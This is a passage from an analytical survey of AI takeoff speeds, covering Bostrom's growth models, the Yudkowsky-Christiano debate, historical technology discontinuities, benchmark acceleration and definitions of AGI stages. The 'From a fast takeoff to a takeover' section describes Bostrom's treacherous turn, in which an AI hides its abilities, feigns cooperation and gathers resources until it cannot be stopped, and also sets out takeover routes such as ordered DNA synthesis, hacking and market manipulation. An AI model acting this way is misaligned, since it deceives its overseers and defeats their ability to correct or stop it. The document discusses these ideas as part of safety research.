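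d*I*/d*t* = *I*², so *I* = 1/(1 − *t*)

This reaches infinity after exactly one year.

| Years | Constant effort | Effort grows with intelligence | Effort grows and recalcitrance falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 7.4 | none |
| 5 | 6 | 148 | none |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so the third equation must fail at some point. The important question is how far above human level it fails, which can't be calculated from the equation itself.

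Bostrom's example is a version of the third case. Before the crossover, a constant amount of human effort doubles the AI's ability every 18 months, which implies that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. At the crossover, the AI contributes as much effort as the humans do, and the next doubling takes 7.5 months. The AI reaches ten times its crossover ability after about fifteen and a half months and a thousand times just before the equation breaks down at 18 months. Recalcitrance follows the same curve throughout and no new invention arrives, so the explosive growth comes from the effort the AI adds.

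Bostrom took the 18-month doubling from Moore's law, the historical trend in computer chips, combined with progress in software. As Thorstad points out, this misreads the chip trend, because the effort behind it grew about eighteenfold instead of staying constant. But ability grew so much at the same time that recalcitrance would still have fallen, roughly as 1/*I*^0.8 instead of 1/*I*. In the table's third case, growth would then diverge after about fifteen months instead of twelve. In this model, growth diverges if recalcitrance falls as any fixed power of intelligence, however small, and is slower than exponential if recalcitrance rises in the same way. The weak points are therefore using chips as a guide to how hard it is to improve AI and assuming that research effort rises in proportion to the AI's ability.

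Bostrom also gives reasons why recalcitrance might drop suddenly near human level. Researchers might be missing one key insight, and finding it could take an AI from well below human level to well above it. There might also be an "overhang", a supply of resources that the AI can use as soon as it is clever enough. For example, an AI that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding but at a computer's speed might master the Library of Congress in weeks. Spare computers might also let the AI's owners run vast numbers of copies of it.

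A participant in an online reading group, *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, asked why such an AI wouldn't already have read most of the internet while it was learning to read. Developers usually exploit easy sources of improvement as soon as they can, so few should remain when the AI reaches human level. Another participant replied that weaker AIs might be unable to use these resources at all, but admitted that this explains one sudden change by assuming another. Later events supported the objection, as developers trained large language models on much of the public internet while the models were still far below human level at most tasks.

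### From a fast takeoff to a takeover

The argument for a takeover starts with the gap between the leading project and the next. Bostrom looks at six military and space technologies that the superpowers raced to develop in the twentieth century. The second country trailed the first by between one month (for human spaceflight) and sixty months (for missiles with several independently aimed warheads). If the gap between AI projects is a few months and takeoff lasts a few days, the leading project completes its takeoff before any other project starts one.

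A longer takeoff can have the same result if most of the progress comes at the end. Suppose takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and the leader is six months ahead. When the leader finishes, its rival is still three months short of the crossover. So this step requires a takeoff that is steep compared with the leader's head start, but not a break in any trend. Smooth exponential or faster growth may be enough.

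The leader may then have a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. A jump in intelligence does not guarantee this advantage, because the leader must still turn intelligence into power. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not conquer the world. Bostrom suggests several reasons why a superintelligent AI might act differently. War would have brought terrible losses, but a large enough technological lead could let an AI win with few. A single AI would also have no fellow conspirators who might betray it, and it might be more willing than people are to take gambles that could lose it everything.

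In the argument so far, the winner could be a government or a company that keeps its AI under control. For the AI itself to take over, it must also have goals that conflict with its makers', a possibility Bostrom argues for separately. Such an AI would have a reason to behave well while people could still shut it down or change it, and to stop once they no longer could. Bostrom calls this change the treacherous turn. In his scenario, the AI hides how capable it has become, pretends to cooperate, gathers money and computing power, and acts openly only when it no longer needs secrecy. If that is possible, good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of safety, because an honest AI and a patient deceptive one would both pass.

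A treacherous turn doesn't require a jump in ability, because an AI could wait for years while its abilities and responsibilities gradually grew. But a jump would make the turn much harder to prevent. If abilities rise slowly, some AIs will probably try deception before they are good at it, and people can catch them and learn from the failures. In a fast takeoff, an AI might skip that stage, going from too weak to attempt deception to too strong for anyone to stop. People would also have less time to build other AIs that could watch it.

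### Rivals, factories and services

The objection about rivals goes back to UberTool. Companies copy ideas, hire each other's staff and buy the same equipment, so a leader's advantage tends to shrink. Bostrom replies that a follower who falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries, and that an AI made of perfectly loyal parts would keep secrets better than a human company. Yudkowsky adds that large enough returns outweigh every other factor. For example, if one trick turned an AI into a superintelligence in five seconds, no rival would find it in time.

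That example is deliberately extreme, and in ordinary cases the leader's AI has to compete with many other researchers. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* objects that rapid self-improvement can produce a single winner only if it is also the fastest route to better AI. If an AI gains more from discoveries made elsewhere than from its own, all the leading projects can improve quickly together. A reading-group participant made a related point about Bostrom's crossover, that promising projects often attract extra investment but rarely grow enough to rival the rest of the world's useful research.

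Yudkowsky thinks the rest of the world is less formidable than it looks. Most people are not scientists, most scientists work in other fields, and those in the right field spend much of their time on administration, teaching or repeating others' work. Human researchers also communicate slowly and need years of schooling, whereas a company can copy a trained AI. These are fair reasons to doubt that an AI needs billions of human-sized minds to compete with humanity, but the relevant competitors are rival projects, which would have AIs of their own.

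Even an AI far ahead in software needs chips, energy and a way to act in the physical world. It also has to deal with governments, which Bostrom expects would want to seize or shut down a project they thought was close to takeoff, if they noticed in time. Yudkowsky's best-known answer is a scenario in which an AI works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order. It then persuades someone to mix the results, which form a primitive molecular factory that can build better ones. Bostrom retells this scenario and argues that one human helper might be enough.

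It is hard to know how much weight to give this scenario. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold had largely solved protein structure prediction by 2020, without general intelligence, and no molecular factories have followed. Predicting structures once looked like the great obstacle, but designing new molecular machines is much harder. A superintelligence might still manage it, though the later steps rest mainly on the assumption that something far cleverer than humans would find a way. Bostrom warns against relying on the details, and also mentions slower methods, such as hacking weapons and manipulating markets or politics, which would give people more time to respond.

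Another objection is that there may never be a single AI to take over. The engineer Eric Drexler developed this idea most fully in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pictured a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task, such as translating a document, designing a chip or testing a new training method. Together they could do anything people can do, including developing more services. AI would still speed up AI research, perhaps dramatically, but progress would be spread across an industry with many developers and customers. No service would need a long-term plan of its own, so none would make a treacherous turn.

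The usual reply is that customers will want agents. Coordinating a hundred services is tiresome, and a company that can hand a whole project to one AI may outcompete one that can't. Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments suggest that agents would also have a technical advantage, since a mind divided into parts that communicate poorly does worse on many problems, and parts that share a goal need not guard against one another. An ambitious agent could also use all the available services, but so could everybody trying to stop it. By the time it appeared, its opponents might already have excellent AI for security, research and manufacturing, in which case it would need a much larger lead to overpower them.

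That would make a takeover by one AI less likely, but it would not necessarily keep humans in charge. Yudkowsky points out that nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. If improvements spread freely among millions of AIs, the AIs might stay close to one another in ability while people fell further behind.

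## 2016 to 2025: the search for jumps in the record

Until 2014, people argued about takeoff mostly from theory and analogy. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, years before most experts had expected. Both sides of the argument began to cite recent AI progress as evidence, and researchers searched the histories of AI and older technologies for jumps.

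### Christiano's test

The best-known case for a gradual takeoff is *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It proposes a test that anyone can check against economic statistics, in which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy normally grows 3–4% a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year would require 100%.

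Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) quote the essay at length and debate it. Its central claim is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that already transforms the economy. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much, trained an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and made very large profits for six months. A sudden takeoff requires everyone to have missed that opportunity.

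A "slow" takeoff in this sense can still be very rapid. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI can replace human workers perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. In the table, human output stays constant at 1.

| Years before the first one-year doubling begins | AI output | Total output | Growth over the following year |
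|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the four years before the one-year doubling begins, and a little ordinary growth in human output makes it a full doubling, so this takeoff counts as slow. But an economist living through it would see nothing remarkable in the first year, and four years later the economy would be doubling annually.

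If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as humans do. Total output has then grown about 12% in four years, plus ordinary growth, so the takeoff counts as fast. AI output follows a smooth exponential in both cases, so the test measures how fast output grows, not whether a trend has broken.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* points out that if you graph slow and fast takeoff together, the slow path is higher at every point, because AI has large effects earlier. Yudkowsky thinks this is misleading because it assumes that superintelligence arrives on the same date either way, while people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later.

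### The 2021 exchange

In September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay and then argued with him in an online chat. They disagreed mainly about whether an AI able to take over the world would have slightly weaker predecessors that were already earning trillions of dollars. Christiano thought it would. Yudkowsky mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

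Yudkowsky argued that having 95% of a technology gives less than a tenth of its effects. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design but have never built a spacecraft. No cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas launched a year earlier and reached a tenth of its transactions. Regulation also weakens the link between ability and output. If designing a vaccine takes a day and getting permission to sell it takes many months, an AI that designs one in an hour adds almost nothing to the economy.

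Christiano answers the chimpanzee argument by saying that AI developers try to make each system useful, whereas evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. He therefore expects the usefulness of AI to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that evolution still found a small design change that produced a huge range of new abilities, so such changes exist. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that AI developers will find one late and all at once, because they are looking for such changes and might find a weak version early.

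They also disagreed about self-improvement. Christiano expected AI to double the speed of AI research at some point, then perhaps double it again six months later and again three months after that. He thought AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and that it would be strange if this happened only once AI was thousands of times faster. Yudkowsky objected that feedback loops don't work so gently, and returned to the example of a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out when *k*, the number of new neutrons each neutron produces, is 0.999 and grows without limit when it is 1.001.

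The nuclear example supports Yudkowsky less than it appears to, because people can see the threshold coming by counting neutrons. Below the threshold, each starting neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. The physicists in Chicago used such counts to predict when their pile would become self-sustaining. If AI research were nearing a similar threshold, the speed-up from AI would grow rapidly. But this would provide a warning only if people measured the speed-up and *k* rose slowly enough for the measurements to be useful.

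Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a bet and mostly failed. Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, would soon earn something under $10 million a year and then double its revenue annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. Christiano complained, fairly, that someone who predicts so little in advance can't claim afterwards that events proved him right. They came closest to a bet when discussing economic growth. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow 10% in some year before any catastrophe, though it has not done so yet. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario.

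### Jumps in older technologies

Each side had its favourite examples. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, spent several years gathering a larger collection. In *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group measured the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a machine scored 600 five years ago, the record had been rising by two points a year until then, and a new machine scores 800. The 200-point gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took five years, so the jump is 95 years. The group called a jump large if it exceeded 100 years, and "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

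*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 37 trends (38 in its summary). Ten events caused large, robust jumps, and 32% of the trends had at least one such jump. These jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend.

Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. In 1945, nuclear weapons raised this to about 4,500 times as powerful. They relied on recently discovered physics, a chain reaction with a threshold, and a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Yet Grace found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

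The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the record for ocean liners. Aeroplanes had been improving steadily for years, but their speed could not affect the transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The record then reflected all those years of progress at once. Somebody who had followed aircraft instead of ocean crossings would have been much less surprised by the jump.

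The size of a jump also depends on the curve researchers fit to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any previous ship. AI Impacts measured this as a jump of around 400 years against a straight line or an exponential. But warship size, which the group used as a stand-in, had been growing along an even steeper curve, and the jump is only 11 or 13 years against that curve.

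Selection is a bigger problem for estimating a base rate. The researchers started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, and they deliberately looked for cases that had. Grace therefore treats 32% as, at best, an upper limit for an ordinary trend.

The sample contains weak evidence for Christiano's view. Trends in particular features of products, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps of any kind, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. This fits the idea that progress is smoother in the things people care about most, though Grace left that question open. Less reassuringly, a jump may often be the start of a faster period. The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 trends, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump.

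### How long AI took to cross the human range

Only two of the trends, chess and recognizing objects in photographs, concerned AI, and neither had a substantial jump. AI Impacts also asked how long AI took to progress from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players, since a sudden takeoff seems less likely if AI usually takes decades to make that progress.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first complete chess program, from 1957, at an Elo rating of about 800, the level of a beginner. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match doesn't prove that it was stronger overall. The best program's rating first passed the highest human rating in 2006, 49 years after the first complete program.

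Grace (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that AI took more than thirty years to cross that range. Programs were better than beginners by 1987, and AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Korzekwa (2020) finds in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* that AI took about twenty years to reach a high professional level at the video game, though not necessarily the champion's level.

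AI crossed the range of human performance much faster in classifying photographs. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI passed untrained people in 2012 and a trained person in 2015.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Better than a beginner, by 1987 | Best human player, 2017 | More than 30 |
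| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional, 2018 | About 20 |
| Labelling photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

The photograph result is hard to compare with the others. The untrained level is based on five volunteers, and the trained level on the better of two people who had practised on the test. Nobody labels photographs as a career, so there are no champions to set the upper level, and the range between the two levels may be unusually narrow.

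Language models have also improved quickly. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* compares them with people on technical and scientific tests, and finds that the best models passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in the field in 2025. Going from average to expert took about three years across many subjects, much less time than it took in chess, although data on human performance is sparse.

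Chess is more informative about what happens at the top of the human range. Chess programs kept improving at about the same rate when they passed the best human. The best program's rating rose by about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006, and by about 47 points a year from then until July 2020, when it reached 3,558. The comparison is rough, because the early ratings come from a graph without clear sources, and programs and humans mostly play in separate pools.

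### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

AI took thirty years to master Go. Progress looks gradual when averaged over that period, but it was fast at the end. In 2015, the best programs before AlphaGo played like strong amateurs. AlphaGo beat a professional that October, Lee Sedol five months later and Ke Jie in 2017. In October 2017, DeepMind revealed a version that had learned only by playing against itself. It won 89 out of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie.

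Yudkowsky and Christiano drew opposite lessons from this history. Yudkowsky thought a small amount of new technology had broken the trend in Go. Christiano attributed the break to a large laboratory entering a small field, in which single programmers had often written the best programs. He predicted that playing strength plotted against research spending would follow an ordinary curve, though he admitted that he did not know the details. If he was right, AlphaGo could be a jump over time without being a jump relative to the money spent on research.

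This matters for later AI because an industry that already spends hundreds of billions of dollars cannot suddenly increase its spending a thousandfold. Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

Yudkowsky thought the size of the industry was irrelevant. Technology companies were already spending billions on software in 2015, but no other team of about fifteen people with Google's chips was building a Go program. The crucial project might again be in a minor part of a large field, where few people are looking. Christiano's argument is much stronger if more advanced AI develops from products that companies already sell than if it comes from somewhere else.

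AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, makes the disagreement clearer. One algorithm learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, and became superhuman at each within 24 hours. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to this case in their later discussion, Christiano asked whether neural networks had caused a noticeable jump in the quality of chess programs. The jump was apparently small. AI Impacts puts AlphaZero's rating just below 3,500, reading it from a small chart with unclear labels. On the trend from 2006 to 2020, the best program would have reached that rating less than two years later.

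AlphaZero was a big change in how much human knowledge a program needed. Earlier chess programs contained decades of hand-written knowledge about chess, while AlphaZero mastered three games without any of it. Chess ratings could not have measured this change because they track only playing strength, which shows little more than steady progress.

### Emergent abilities in language models

The same measurement problem came up with language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, listed dozens of abilities that appeared to be emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extending the results of smaller models. On one test of simple arithmetic, for example, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If abilities really appeared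 this way, a company might train a slightly larger model and find that it could do something dangerous that no previous model could do at all.

In a 2023 reply, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attributed the apparent jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides steady improvement much as in the 50-step example. They found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tests involved just two scoring methods, both of which ignore partial success. They also made image-recognition models appear to gain abilities suddenly just by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

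This explained many of the sharp curves, but perhaps not all. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by their size. On some tests, performance stayed near chance until prediction passed a threshold and then began to improve, even with scores that gave credit for partial progress. Also, after an ability has appeared, researchers can often find a measure on which it grew smoothly, but that doesn't mean they could have chosen the measure and predicted the date beforehand.

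More recent work has moved from test questions to ordinary jobs. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* describes a 2026 study of thousands of real tasks. It examined whether AI's ability to do such work arrives in "crashing waves", going from almost no success to almost complete success within a few years, or more gradually, as a "rising tide". The researchers found mostly a rising tide.

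According to MIT Sloan, the best models' success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from 60% to over 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. The success rate was only six or seven percentage points lower on tasks that were ten times as long.

Those two figures can also be read as a dramatic increase in the length of tasks AI can do. If making a task ten times longer lowers the success rate by six or seven points, then a gain of ten points lets the AI handle tasks roughly 30 to 45 times as long with the same success rate. The 60% mark would have moved from an hour and a half to more than a working week in about fifteen months. This assumes that success keeps falling at the same slow rate as tasks get longer, which may not be true. But the calculation explains how one group can honestly describe a gentle rise in success on tasks while another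 describes explosive growth in the length of those tasks.

### Did reasoning models break the trend?

Reasoning models are the best candidate for a recent break in the trend. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them to do this largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

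The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. When Epoch AI separated reasoning models from non-reasoning models, the best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning models by 6.

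Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this more carefully. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the data, including a straight line, an exponential and a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted the next six months. They did this for the capabilities index, time horizons, a combined mathematics score and WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code. Progress had clearly sped up on the first three. A separate straight line for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models, described the data best. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so a gradual speed-up without a break remains possible.

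The initial jump was far smaller than the ten years of progress that AI Impacts required for even a moderate jump. The record was 130 in June 2024, and o1-mini scored 136.6 less than three months later. At the old rate of 6 points a year, that gain would have taken a little over a year, so by AI Impacts' method the jump was about ten months. At 8 points a year, it was about seven months. Epoch's margin of error for o1-mini runs from 133 to 138, so the jump could have been as small as three months.

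The change in speed mattered more. The best models took 21 months to get from o1-mini's score to the 162.5 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached in June 2026. At 6 points a year, it would have taken more than four years. Apart from OpenAI's full o1 in December 2024, no new record in those 21 months beat the previous one by more than about 3 points.

The leads also got shorter. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in 2023. Since February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, and half of the leading models have held it for about seven weeks or less. So far, the faster trend has not given any one company a longer lead.

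It is less certain that reasoning models caused the speed-up. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* finds that time horizons started growing faster in February or March 2024, months before o1-preview came out, and that several models without built-in reasoning lie on the faster line. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in time horizons to October 2024. With so few models, a handful of results can move the date by months. Companies were also making several changes at about the same time, including using more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, so their effects are hard to separate.

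It is also unclear how general the speed-up was. The three measures that accelerated mostly concern mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, followed a straight line, although Epoch had only a year of earlier data for it. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* also finds almost entirely linear progress and no sign of a new regime. But its hardest questions are too easy to measure the most capable models well, and it leaves out tasks in which an AI must act over many steps.

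METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software and found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but the rates varied widely. The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about 0.6 times a year, or once every twenty months. Progress in mathematics and programming seems to have roughly doubled in speed during 2024 after a small jump, but the evidence for other kinds of work appears much weaker.

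### Stages nobody has reached

AI Impacts' 14% is a poor estimate of the probability that AI will reach its next stage by a jump, because the study counted jumps worth more than a century of progress, and much smaller ones matter in AI. If a company made two years' progress in a month, AI Impacts would not call that even a moderate jump, yet it might carry the company past an entire stage before anyone outside noticed. The study provides little evidence about how often jumps of that size happen.

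Nearly all of this history also comes from a period when humans did the research. Progress in computer chess did not speed up as programs passed the best human, but no chess program was designing its successor. The chess record is therefore good evidence that human level is not a special point for a machine that only plays chess, though it is poor evidence about an AI that does AI research. Only recent measurements inside AI companies bear directly on AI that does such research.

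Yudkowsky's scenario is especially hard to test against the past, because it allows smooth progress up to an unknown threshold. Christiano's view is easier to prove wrong, because he named an event that should come first. But if superintelligence arrives within a few years, his prediction could fail even without a jump in ability.

If world output first doubled within a single year in 2028, a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition would require it to have already doubled between the start of 2024 and the end of 2027. If output grew about 3% a year from 2024 to 2026, it would have to grow about 83% in 2027. AI could improve smoothly and still produce a fast takeoff by this definition, because the economy had no time to react.

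## 2023 to 2026: how the stages are defined now

Christiano's test measures AI's effect on the world economy, so it can date a takeoff only after growth has changed. Most definitions since 2023 rely on earlier signs. Some compare an AI with individual people, and some with whole organisations. Others depend on how much AI research the AI can do, or on what would stop working if the people left. Because these scales measure different things, the same model can be near the top of one and near the bottom of another.

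Common names such as "AGI" don't define the stages precisely. Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI works largely on its own and does better than humans at most of the work that has economic value, while Google defines AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that "humans" here could mean the best human, a random one or the average. Microsoft and OpenAI also reportedly had a definition based on $100 billion in profits, which a company might earn from a product that isn't general.

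In 2024 OpenAI sorted AI into five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. These levels describe kinds of AI but don't specify how good each has to be. According to Arnold & Porter's "What's In A Name?" (November 2026), an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", without changing the legal definition. That definition covers even an AI spam filter, so the term no longer marks a stage in official US documents.

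### Better than how many people?

The most widely used scale is Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, *Position*, 2023), a grid that rates an AI by how well it performs and whether it is narrow or general.

| Level | Performance on a task | Narrow AI at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
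| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Spelling and grammar checkers |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero |

Morris and colleagues rate a general AI at the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. In September 2023, they rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI, although it was already Competent at short essays and simple programming. They define ASI as a general AI at the Superhuman level, so they compare it with the best individual human.

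The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill. For example, most adults can't translate Finnish into English, so even a poor translation program beats the median adult. To be Competent, it has to match the median person who knows both languages. Genewein and colleagues equate their own standard for AGI, roughly the median human, with Competent AGI, but the two standards differ greatly on skills that few people learn.

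Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count and how many an AI must pass. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, because people are inconsistent too. The required share can greatly change an AI's level. Suppose an AI is Virtuoso on 70 tasks out of 100, Competent on another 20 and Emerging on the last 10. If an AI must reach a level on 70% of tasks to be rated at that level, this one is a Virtuoso AGI. If the required share is 90%, it is Competent, and at 95% it is Emerging.

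Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also grade generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object to having only two categories, "narrow" and "general", and propose five levels based on how many kinds of task an AI has mastered. This is sensible, since an AI that can do half of all office work is neither narrow nor fully general.

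*A Definition of AGI* replaces levels with a score out of 100, where 100 means matching a well-educated adult. The score covers ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points, from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on a century of test results. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but 4 out of 10 for working memory and zero for storing new long-term memories.

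The total can be misleading because an AI could score 90 and still be unable to form long-term memories, so the paper recommends publishing all ten scores. AI companies can partly hide this problem by letting a model keep a huge amount of text in its working memory, but that takes a lot of computing power and fails on projects that last for weeks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that *A Definition of AGI* also doesn't say whether answering prompts is enough or an AI must act on its own initiative.

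One remedy is to combine the scores with a weighted geometric mean, which low scores reduce more than they reduce an ordinary average. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, does this with ratings on ten scales. With equal weights, nine perfect scores and one of 10% have an ordinary average of 91% and a geometric mean of 79%. If any score is zero, the geometric mean is zero too. That suits a job in which one missing ability stops the work, but it also makes the total depend heavily on how accurately researchers can measure the weakest ability.

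### Better than an organisation

Genewein and colleagues set an even higher bar for ASI, which is ten years' work by tens of thousands of coordinated experts. For a group of 30,000 experts, this means an ASI has to outdo 300,000 person-years of expert work in one year.

This standard doesn't require any single AI to be smarter than a person, so Bostrom's collective superintelligence might be enough to meet it. Genewein and colleagues count millions of copies working together as a single ASI. A company could, in principle, supply the 300,000 years by running 300,000 copies of an expert-level AI for a year, or 10,000 copies at thirty times human speed. The copies would still have to coordinate at least as well as the experts and outperform them on virtually every kind of task, including those that are hard to divide.

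An AI that matched human experts in every field but didn't surpass them would fall between AGI and ASI. Genewein and colleagues say it would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, but they don't give it a separate name.

They are relaxed about these boundaries because they think of intelligence as a continuum. Their model for this is the Legg–Hutter score, which two of the report's contributors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed in 2007:

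score of agent π = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(π, *μ*)

Here *μ* is a task, *V* is the agent's expected reward on it, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the task. The sum runs over every task that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit halves a task's weight, so a task with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 30-bit description about one in a billion.

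AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has seen and chooses the actions with the best expected reward, has the highest possible score. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate the score exactly, because both would require unlimited computation. Still, AIXI and the score show that "more intelligent than any human" can have a precise meaning, and that human level is not a special point in the mathematics.

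The score is much less useful as a practical yardstick. Its weights favour very simple tasks, so an AI could learn to design a working fusion reactor and hardly improve its score. Program length also depends on the programming language, so changing the language can change which of two agents ranks higher. Genewein and colleagues mention that researchers could restrict the score to tasks people care about, but researchers would then have to agree on a list. A continuous scale also doesn't imply continuous progress. The score rises smoothly with computing power if the algorithms are ideal, but real AI may be jagged and improve in steps.

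### Able to do AI research

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, defines its early stages by what AI can do inside an AI company. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the original version, which starts with a superhuman coder. Using 5% of its computing power, the company can run thirty copies of this AI for every human researcher, and each copy finishes coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best coder. A company with 200 researchers would have 6,000 copies, which could do as much coding as 180,000 of its best coders.

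That is far more than a company needs to stop employing programmers. By the end of 2025 the Project had switched to a lower threshold, the Automated Coder (AC), and it now uses five stages.

| Stage | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | With 5% of the company's computing power, AI alone is as productive at coding as the human coders would be without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI alone has as much research taste as a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the best one |
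| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | The AI's lead over the best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | The AI at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | The AI's lead over the best human is twice that human's lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. The last two stages concern general ability, and each has a more concrete test. A TED-AI could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It would have to manage any tenth of those jobs at once with half of the country's AI computing power, but it wouldn't have to do all of them at once.

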